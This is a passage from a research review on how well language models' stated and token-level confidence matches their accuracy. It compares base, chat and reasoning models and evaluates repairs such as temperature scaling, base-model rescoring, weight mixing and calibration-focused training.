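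The angle alone doesn't prove this, because the correlation between the two probes' outputs depends on $w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and this can be large even when $w_1^\top w_2$ is zero. But the conclusion fits how models behave, and because the probes came from a base model, it suggests that the problem starts before post-training.

### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

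The idea of having a model state calibrated confidence in its own answers goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans's *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label, the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. If GPT-3 solved 40% of one type of subtraction problem, every problem of that type was labeled 40%.

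They then tested the model on two other sets of questions. One had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", and the other had multiplication and division problems. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The constant is the single confidence that scored best on the training questions.

| Confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
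|---|---|---|
| Stated, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence generalized reasonably well to the first set, but on the second, multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant and worse than the model's own answer probabilities. Lin and colleagues describe it as generalizing reasonably well to both. Both results are somewhat uncertain because another comparison in the paper gives different figures for stated confidence, 0.290 and 0.127.

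The model may have learned little more than which questions look hard. In that second comparison, a simple formula based on the operation, the number of digits and the number format scored 0.297 on questions with several right answers, almost the same as the model's 0.290. On multiplication and division, the formula did clearly worse than the model, at 0.177. However, training worked slightly better when Lin and colleagues replaced words like "low" and "high" with arbitrary names like "john" and "sam", so the model wasn't just copying how people use those words.

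All of these questions were arithmetic, so the experiment provides little evidence about calibration in history or medicine. Even within arithmetic, GPT-3 was underconfident on questions with several right answers, because it answered them correctly much more often than the training questions.

### Why Tian and Xiong reached different conclusions

Tian and colleagues varied only the prompt, without fine-tuning. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (science exam questions), and on all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models answered in free text. With one prompt, the model gave its best guess and the probability that it was right. With another, it gave four guesses and a probability for each. For comparison, the team measured sampled-answer confidence from ten answers. The table shows ECE averaged over the five models, calculated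 from the paper's figures.

| Confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.106 | 0.228 | 0.428 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.057 | 0.220 | 0.382 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.256 |

Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence often halved expected calibration error. With one guess, this happened only on TriviaQA. On the other two datasets, most of the improvement came from asking the model for four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Phrases such as "likely" worked about as well as a single number, and having the model explain its reasoning first did not help.

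Better-calibrated confidence was not always more useful. After temperature scaling, the Brier score for stated confidence (with one guess) was worse than for sampling on TriviaQA in four of the five models, but better on TruthfulQA in all five.

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three other models on eight datasets covering maths, dates, counting, common sense, law and business ethics. When the models gave one guess and no explanation, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5. Average AUROC was 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is chance, so stated confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

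The two sets of results are compatible. Tian and colleagues' low errors come mainly from TriviaQA, which was easy for these models. On TruthfulQA, their average ECE with one guess was 0.38, the same as GPT-3.5's average on Xiong and colleagues' tasks.

The prompts also differed. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, its ECE on professional law questions fell from 0.44 to 0.17. Average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE, dropped from about 0.90 to 0.59, while accuracy fell by only three points. If changing the prompt can shift confidence this much, a single low ECE is weak evidence that a model's confidence tracks its reliability.

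How stated confidence compares with sampling depends on how the model produces its samples. Tian and colleagues had the models answer immediately. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out its reasoning five times and measured how often the answers agreed. This gave an average ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.25 and 0.56 for the confidence it stated after reasoning once. The difference was greatest on maths problems, where wrong solutions tend to lead to answers that differ from each other.

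Stated confidence therefore has its clearest advantage on short factual questions that a model answers directly. It may have no advantage on multiple-choice questions, since Tan and colleagues found it worse calibrated than token probabilities on MMLU.

### The same confidence in every domain

Xiong and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 show that calibration can vary across domains even when confidence hardly does. Implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

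| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 28% | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Professional law | 46% | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Dates | 47% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 66% | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Business ethics | 67% | 0.23 | 0.90 |

Accuracy varied by 39 percentage points across subjects, while average stated confidence varied by only about five. Someone could therefore have predicted the model's calibration error on a new subject from its accuracy alone.

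GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 on business ethics to 0.31 on GSM8K, which was its worst task only because the prompt did not allow any working. With working, GPT-4 solved 94% of the problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer, so its ECE fell to 0.06. But its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.5.

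### Base and chat versions compared

Tian and colleagues tested only RLHF models, so none of these results show what post-training did. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published results on MMLU for confidence that models stated as percentages, using the same six pairs of models and four set-ups as in their P(True) test. The table shows ECE.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, assistant's turn | Chat, user's turn |
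|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.649 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.585 | 0.654 | 0.461 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.592 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.547 | 0.677 | 0.362 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |

All six chat models were worse calibrated than their base versions, both with a plain prompt and with the answer in the assistant's turn. The chat models were also worse on average when confidence was stated in phrases from "very low" to "very high", with an ECE of 0.501 compared with 0.340 for the base models. With the answer in the user's turn, however, the chat models' ECE was 0.240, better than that of the base models.

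This need not contradict Tian and colleagues, who asked each model about its own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options. Suppose a model is right on 85% of questions and gives 90% confidence for any answer it is asked about. Its ECE is 0.05 on its own guesses but 0.65 over all four options, because only 25% of those are right.

The studies also made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared two readouts of the same chat model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared a chat model with its base version. Stated confidence could therefore be the better readout for a chat model and still be worse than it was before post-training. The percentages in the 2026 Sanz-Guerrero study were also not quite what a user would see, because the team chose the whole percentage from 0% to 100% with the highest probability after correcting for how likely each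 was without the question.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, asked base and chat models only about the answers they had chosen, and got a different result. They tested three pairs of models on grade-school science (ARC-Easy), MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, base → chat | Stated confidence, base → chat | ECE, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
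| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 81% → 82% | 50% → 60% | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| | MMLU | 72% → 72% | 60% → 69% | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85% → 83% | 27% → 39% | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 80% → 83% | 77% → 94% | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| | MMLU | 60% → 60% | 85% → 92% | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 57% → 69% | 48% → 92% | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 82% → 82% | 49% → 90% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
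| | MMLU | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 71% → 76% | 47% → 91% | 0.240 → 0.159 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine cases, but ECE fell in six of them. The reason is clearest for Llama. Its average stated confidence was about 48% on every test for the base version and about 91% for the chat version, although accuracy differed by 14 points or more between tests. In effect, post-training replaced one default number with another. The new default is closer to the model's accuracy when that accuracy is above about 70%, the midpoint between the two defaults. Llama's accuracy was above this midpoint on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where its calibration improved, and below it on MMLU, where its calibration got worse.

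This also explains the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. When only a quarter of the answers are right, a higher default confidence will nearly always make calibration worse. So whether post-training appears to help or harm stated confidence can depend mainly on how many answers are right.

The same model's default confidence can differ between experiments, however. The average stated confidence of the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B was between 39% and 69% in this study, but 88% in an experiment by Miao and Ungar, who used a different prompt.

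### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering tend to do better. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with ordinary chat models built on the same base models or, in one case, with the same model's non-reasoning mode. On six datasets, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical throughout, so one set may be a copying error.)

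The table shows two other pairs of models on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions. The reasoning model is listed second in each pair.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA / NonambigQA | ECE, TriviaQA / NonambigQA | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 72% / 52% | 0.129 / 0.297 | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 73% / 49% | 0.042 / 0.195 | 0.77 / 0.69 |
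| GLM-4 32B | 81% / 64% | 0.084 / 0.246 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 82% / 57% | 0.029 / 0.209 | 0.85 / 0.78 |

The reasoning models were less confident overall, and their confidence dropped more on the harder questions, by seven or eight points compared with one to three for the ordinary chat models. But accuracy dropped by about 25 points, so their confidence still dropped far too little.

Yoon and colleagues traced the benefit to exploring alternatives and backtracking. When they removed these steps from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of such reasoning, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on special training. Asking for four guesses has a similar benefit, since it also makes the model consider other answers.

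In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, and found that they were still overconfident. The models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which were easy for them, but poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. Their stated confidence was often above 85% even when they were wrong.

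Across the five datasets, ECE was higher where accuracy was lower. If an overconfident model always stated the same confidence, its ECE and accuracy would have a correlation of exactly −1. Gemini's correlation rounded to −1, and Claude's was −0.69. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five datasets, but they suggest that Claude adjusted its confidence to the task more than Gemini did.

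More reasoning improved calibration only when it also improved accuracy. On GPQA, raising the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini from low to high increased average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, where answers depend mostly on whether the model has memorized a fact, accuracy barely rose and ECE increased. On questions that o3-mini got wrong at every level of effort, its ECE rose by seven points with more reasoning because it became more confident in its mistakes.

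These models date from the winter of 2024–25. Newer models are more accurate, which alone lowers ECE, so the most useful tests are those that current models still often fail. Training that directly rewards calibrated statements is another possible remedy, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that such training has few alternatives to learn from when a model nearly always states similar confidence values.

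### Why base models are seldom tested

Researchers need to know what confidence the base model would have stated to show that post-training eroded it. This is hard to measure because a base model may answer a request for its confidence with any number that often follows such text. Developers also rarely release the base versions of their most capable models.

Solved examples can show a base model what to do, but they also influence the confidence it states. Lin and colleagues found that when they used the same examples for every question, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence level given in the most recent one, so they drew new examples at random for each question. GPT-3 was still visibly miscalibrated with a few examples and began to improve at 25. With 50, it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version.

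The task was probably much harder for the base models tested by Sanz-Guerrero et al. and Proskurina et al. Sanz-Guerrero et al. included no examples in their prompts, so Llama's constant 48% may show only that the base version did not understand the task. If so, post-training taught the model to respond to the question, and its effect on any underlying sense of confidence remains unknown. The same problem makes it hard to interpret improvements, such as those that Terranova et al. found across languages and Cruz et al. found with some numeric prompts.

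When a model's stated confidence hasn't been measured, researchers sometimes substitute confidence measured another way. Mei and colleagues note that GPT-4 before RLHF had a much lower expected calibration error on MMLU than any of the reasoning models they tested. But OpenAI calculated GPT-4's error from the probabilities it assigned to answer letters, while the reasoning models stated their confidence in text. The different methods could account for the entire difference in calibration error.

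Lin and colleagues' method offers a fairer test. For each test question, researchers could draw 50 new examples from a different subject, each with a question, an answer and a confidence, and show the same examples to the base and chat versions of one model. They would need to report AUROC and average confidence as well as ECE, to distinguish a model that recognizes its mistakes from one whose default confidence happens to match its accuracy.

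## Whether calibration can be restored and carried to new domains

Most of the corrections that researchers have tried reduce calibration error on new tasks, but they often leave much more error on those tasks than on the ones used to fit them. If post-training only rescaled a model's confidence, and did so in the same way on every task, a single correction would restore calibration on all of them. Needing to refit the correction for each task suggests that the effect of post-training varies between tasks. If a correction works only with help from the base model, the chat model may have lost information.

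### One temperature for every task

He and colleagues tried several corrections to the option probabilities of Llama 2 Chat 70B on their seven multiple-choice tasks. Dividing the logits by 2.5 on every task, as Anthropic had done with its RLHF models, was a strong baseline, but the best temperature could differ greatly between tasks. Fitting a separate temperature to each task from five labelled questions did not solve this problem, and on some tasks it left calibration worse than no correction did. Five questions give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points.

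When a model's accuracy changes between tasks but its confidence doesn't, the temperature needed to calibrate it changes too. Suppose a chat model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99% on every two-option question. A temperature of 2.1 calibrates it in a subject where it is right 90% of the time, but leaves it 30 points overconfident in a subject where it is right 60% of the time. The second subject needs a temperature of 11. The chat version of Gemma 3 12B is roughly in this position, because its average confidence is nearly constant at over 90%.

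In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fitted temperature transfers. They fitted the temperature either to exam-style multiple-choice questions or to Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, then measured four chat models on similar exam-style questions. The table shows the models' ECE.

| Model | No correction | Fitted to exam questions | Fitted to Alpaca |
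|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The Alpaca temperature worked almost as well as the exam temperature for Olmo 2, helped Mistral a little, and left the other two models worse calibrated than with no correction. (ECE can't show whether it sharpened Llama's probabilities further or flattened them too much.) Someone without labelled exam questions could not have known which result to expect.

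### Fitting a temperature to the base model

The base model can provide a target when there are too few labels. He and colleagues chose the temperature that brought the chat model's option probabilities closest to the base model's:

$$\min_T \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat},T}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big).$$

They arranged five questions from a task in all 120 possible orders. For each order, they gave the model the first four questions with answers and used its probabilities for the fifth. This was the only correction they tested that beat the uncorrected model on all seven tasks. The five questions provide more information this way because each gives a whole distribution to match, while a label shows only whether one answer was right. Like the rest of their analysis, the method relies on the base model being calibrated on the task.

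It also has trouble with questions on which the two models choose different answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that matching the two models on every question made chat models underconfident. Suppose a question has two options and the base model gives the chat model's choice a probability of only 30%. No temperature can lower the chat model's confidence in its choice below 50%, so the closest match is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. Since all questions share one temperature, a few disagreements can push it far too high.

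Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, provided that the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. With more than two options, it doesn't always hold. For example, if the chat model's probabilities are 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 and the base model's are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, the best temperature is only about 1.4. The general problem remains, though, because the base model's confidence in its own answer doesn't indicate whether a different answer is right.

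The DACA method fits the temperature only to questions where the models agree. An answer is more likely to be right when the models agree on it, so these questions aren't typical. For example, a base model might be 70% confident on each of 100 questions and get 70 right. If the chat model agrees on 80 of them and 62 of those answers are right, 70% is too low a target for the 80. If it gets only six of the other 20 right, 70% is far too high for those. The errors nearly cancel across all 100 questions, because the chat model gets 68 right. The method should therefore work well when the two models have similar accuracy, but should leave the chat model underconfident when post-training has made it much more accurate.

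In practice, the method worked about as well as using labels. With a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, it cut the average ECE of the chat version of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for ordinary temperature scaling on labelled questions. MMLU has only about 27 validation questions per subject, which probably worsened the labelled version's result.

Luo and colleagues also calibrated GPT-4o using the base version of Gemma 3 12B, another company's model. This reduced ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. The correction can't have come from GPT-4o's own base model. Gemma's confidence mainly reflected how hard the questions were, which was enough to choose a suitable temperature. The success of such repairs is therefore weak evidence that a chat model's original confidence has survived.

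### Rescoring the chat model's answers

Fitting a temperature in this way requires a shared list of options, so it doesn't extend easily to free-text answers. Tan and colleagues instead give the chat model's finished answer to the base model and use the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence.

Running a second model on every answer is expensive, so they also trained a cheaper version. It uses a linear map from the chat model's final-layer activations, $h_{\text{chat}}$, to those of the base model on the same text:

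$$\min_{W,b}\;\big\|W h_{\text{chat}} + b - h_{\text{base}}\big\|^2.$$

The base model's output layer then turns the mapped activations into probabilities. Training used up to 10,000 questions per dataset, without their correct answers. The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, for comparison, the ECE after scaling with a temperature fitted to labelled training questions.

| Dataset | Chat model's own confidence | Rescored by base model | Linear map | Labelled temperature |
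|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Rescoring removed over 80% of the error on TriviaQA but less than half of it on Natural Questions. The rest came from the base model's score, which was still much too high for many wrong answers.

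This doesn't necessarily mean that the base model is badly calibrated on Natural Questions, because average token probability tends to overstate confidence in answers of more than one token, especially on hard questions. If the base model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.98, the average is 0.64, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.29. The gap is smaller on an easier question with token probabilities of 0.85 and 0.98, where the average is 0.92 and the probability of the whole name is 0.83. MMLU answers are single letters, so this problem doesn't arise, and rescoring worked well there. Nakkiran and colleagues also found base models well calibrated on SimpleQA's hard questions when they measured confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording.

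Another possible cause is that the base model is scoring a chat model's answer that it might not have given itself. Researchers could separate the two causes by sampling answers from the base model and counting how many agree with the chat model's.

The Brier scores from the same experiments help show whether post-training lost information. Once calibration error is small, most of the remaining difference in Brier score comes from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table compares the chat model's own confidence after temperature scaling with the base model's rescoring. The temperature for TriviaQA comes from labelled questions, and the temperature for MMLU comes from DACA.

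| Chat model | TriviaQA, temperature | TriviaQA, rescored | MMLU, temperature | MMLU, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.185 | 0.179 | 0.162 | 0.147 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.172 |

On TriviaQA, a single temperature made the chat models' confidence about as useful as the base models', as we would expect if post-training had changed only the scale of their confidence. On MMLU, the base models' confidence was clearly better for all three, and the small calibration errors that remained are unlikely to explain the difference. The chat models may have lost information about which exam answers were right. But the base model also provides a second prediction, and an answer that both models favor is more likely to be right even if neither has lost information.

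### Whether the linear map transfers

Tan and colleagues trained the linear map on one of the four free-text datasets and tested it on the others. On average, ECE was 0.0005 lower than when training and test questions came from the same dataset, so changing datasets made no practical difference. A temperature fitted to labelled questions from another dataset raised ECE by 0.089 on average, and by up to 0.216 across the three model families. Tan and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is ineffective when accuracy shifts between datasets.

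Their own figures don't support such a strong conclusion. For Llama, a temperature fitted to the right dataset gave an average ECE of 0.063 over these four datasets. Adding the loss from transfer brings it to about 0.15, still below the linear map's average of 0.20. The map transfers almost perfectly, but it also carries over the base model's error. Its advantages are that it needs no labels and performs more predictably.

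All four datasets contain short factual questions, so the task hardly changes even though the questions come from different sources. Tan and colleagues did not test long answers or complex reasoning. Base models are underconfident on maths problems when they write out their reasoning, so copying their confidence on those problems could replace one calibration error with another.

### Mixing the two models' weights

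Hu and colleagues changed the model itself. They combined the weights of the base and chat versions, which in the simplest case means taking a weighted average:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the chat model. The paper's main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but the plain average performed similarly on the exam questions. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B at different values of $\lambda$. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer output.

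| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | GPQA ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 0.046 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 0.175 | 35.5% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 0.272 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 0.368 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 0.471 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 0.597 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, a model halfway between the base and chat versions was more accurate than either and had half the chat version's calibration error. It had not been fitted to these questions, and the same weights also halved the calibration error on GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Mixing therefore carries over to new subjects better than a fitted temperature does. Hu and colleagues suggest a default $\lambda$ of 0.5, which avoids the need for labelled questions to choose it.

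They call these mixtures superior to the chat model because both accuracy and calibration improve, but this comparison leaves out instruction following and safety, which are much of what post-training is for. The halfway Gemma model followed only 47.5% of the instructions in IFEval, down from 77.1%. The Gemma mixture at $\lambda = 0.9$ kept nearly all of the ability to follow instructions, but it had already lost most of the safety improvement on ToxiGen.

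The trade-off differed in Llama 3.1 8B. At $\lambda = 0.9$, ECE on GPQA fell from 0.320 to 0.080 and accuracy rose slightly, so mixing in a little of the base model restored most of the calibration. But the IFEval score fell from 73% to 39%. In both models, mixing failed to restore calibration without harming the chat model's other behaviour.

Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. This isn't strictly true, because their Qwen2.5 7B mixtures scored up to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. The comparison also matters less to a developer who would be replacing a chat model with a mixture.

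### Fine-tuning for calibration

Other repairs train the chat model further. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune it on labelled questions from the domain where it will be used. One version of their method targets calibration error directly. In each round, it groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Across four chat models, their approach reduced ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07.

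They also argue that a model above a certain accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. This follows from their definition of the threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. In practice, a developer can also correct the finished model's confidence without changing its answers.

Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested this method out of domain. They also proposed their own method, CALM, which gives every token in the vocabulary an adjustable temperature and shift during training. Training fits the model's weights to labelled answers under these settings. It also adjusts the settings to spread out the model's predictions on held-out questions, which requires no labels. The table shows ECE on multiple-choice exam questions.

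| Model | No repair | Xiao et al.'s method, trained on Alpaca | CALM, trained on Alpaca | CALM, trained on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.253 |

After training on Alpaca, the older method helped Mistral, did little for Llama and made the other two models worse. However, Jin and colleagues' version may not have been a fair test of the method, because they measured an ECE of about 0.24 for it when the training and test questions matched, far above the figures in the original paper.

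CALM did at least as well when trained on unrelated instructions from Alpaca as when trained on exam questions, the reverse of the usual pattern. A likely reason is that training on exam questions rewards the model for choosing the right letter. He and colleagues found that this kind of training can make a model overconfident on other questions. The model learns much less about choosing letters from Alpaca, so CALM has less new overconfidence to offset.

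Mistral's large improvement in calibration came with a drop in accuracy from 60% to 52%. Results for Mistral and Llama also varied considerably between training runs. The gain was smaller on free-text questions. After training on PopQA, average calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.085 to 0.067, with almost all of the improvement in Vicuna and Mistral. CALM works by spreading out predictions, so it would probably make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

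### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a reward with an added Brier term. On both familiar and new datasets, it gave better calibration than separate classifiers trained to predict correctness.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with its own under the same training conditions. Its method asks the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model states how likely it is to solve the problem, and the target is the share of its sampled solutions that are right. After answering, it states how likely that answer is to be right, and the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. P(IK) and P(True) measure the same two quantities.

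They trained 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers, then tested them on three sets of non-maths questions. The table shows ECE for the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Model and training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before this training | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7B, correctness reward | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
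| 7B, Brier reward | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, before this training | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B, correctness reward | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, Brier reward | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on all three unfamiliar tests, even though accuracy rose on most of them. This is strong evidence that narrow training on maths can increase overconfidence about other subjects. Both calibration rewards more than reversed the loss of calibration.

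Compared with the correctness reward, CALIBER reduced the 7B model's ECE by 87% on maths, 85% on GPQA, 74% on TriviaQA and 62% on SimpleQA. The relative improvement carried over well, but the remaining error on SimpleQA was ten times as large as on maths. The 7B and 30B models both got only about 5% of SimpleQA questions right. The 30B model's average confidence on SimpleQA fell from 99% with the correctness reward to about 45% with CALIBER, still far above its accuracy.

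A low ECE on a new task didn't always mean that the confidence scores were useful. On GPQA, the 7B CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.093 but an AUROC of only 0.585. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving its average accuracy, 38%, as its confidence on every question. The model had learned to give lower confidence on these questions, but its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model did better, with an AUROC of 0.731.

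Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so the model predicted the individual result before reasoning and the group's success rate afterwards. For the 7B model, the swap barely changed ECE on maths (from 0.028 to 0.024) but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. A developer who compared the two versions only on maths would have had no reason to choose the original targets, which transferred better to SimpleQA.

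### Correcting confidence expressed in words

Confidence in phrases such as "probably" needs a different kind of correction, because rescaling a number doesn't change the text that a user reads. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, first estimate a response's confidence, either from how sure it sounds to three other language models, from its token probabilities, or from agreement among 20 samples. They then correct the average confidence $\mu$ with

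$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(\mu) + b\big),$$

where $w$ stretches the scale and $b$ shifts it. Labelled questions determine both numbers. Finally, the system looks up phrases that convey about the corrected level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the response with them.

They fitted this correction on each of three datasets and tested it on all three, using five chat models. The table shows the average reduction in calibration error when confidence came from agreement among samples.

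| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction helped on every dataset, and two of them worked better on TruthfulQA or MMLU than the correction fitted to that dataset. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset on which models are strongly overconfident produces a stronger correction, which also helps on other datasets if the models are overconfident there too. The same correction would therefore harm a model that was underconfident on the new dataset.

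The same three language models judged how confident both the phrases and the rewritten answers sounded. This could make the correction look more effective than it would to human readers, although Yeh and colleagues checked the models' judgments against human ratings.

### What each repair requires

A repair is only useful if someone has the data and access that it needs.

| Repair | Correct answers needed | Access to the chat model | Base model needed |
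|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | No | Token or option probabilities | No |
| Fitted temperature | Yes | Token or option probabilities | No |
| Matching the base model's option probabilities | A few, for solved examples | Option probabilities | Yes |
| DACA | No | Option probabilities | Yes, but another family's can work |
| Rescoring by the base model | No | Its answers | Yes |
| Linear map | No | Internal activations | Yes |
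| Mixing weights | No | Weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning or calibration rewards | Yes | Weights | No |
| Correcting worded confidence | Yes | Its answers, or also token probabilities | No |

Users of closed models usually can't get the weights or the base version. They can still correct the model's stated confidence if they have labelled questions, or fit a temperature if the developer provides token probabilities. The GPT-4o result suggests that an open base model could replace the unavailable one on multiple-choice questions. An open base model could also rescore a closed model's free-text answers, but Tan and colleagues tested this only with base models from the same family.

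Labels from the new task remain very useful. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a temperature fitted to labelled questions gave a lower ECE than either base-model method in 11 of 12 combinations of chat model and free-text dataset. The fitting took thousands of labelled questions, which have to resemble the new task. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.226 with the fitted temperature and 0.039 with rescoring, probably because MMLU's large training set consists of questions from other exams.
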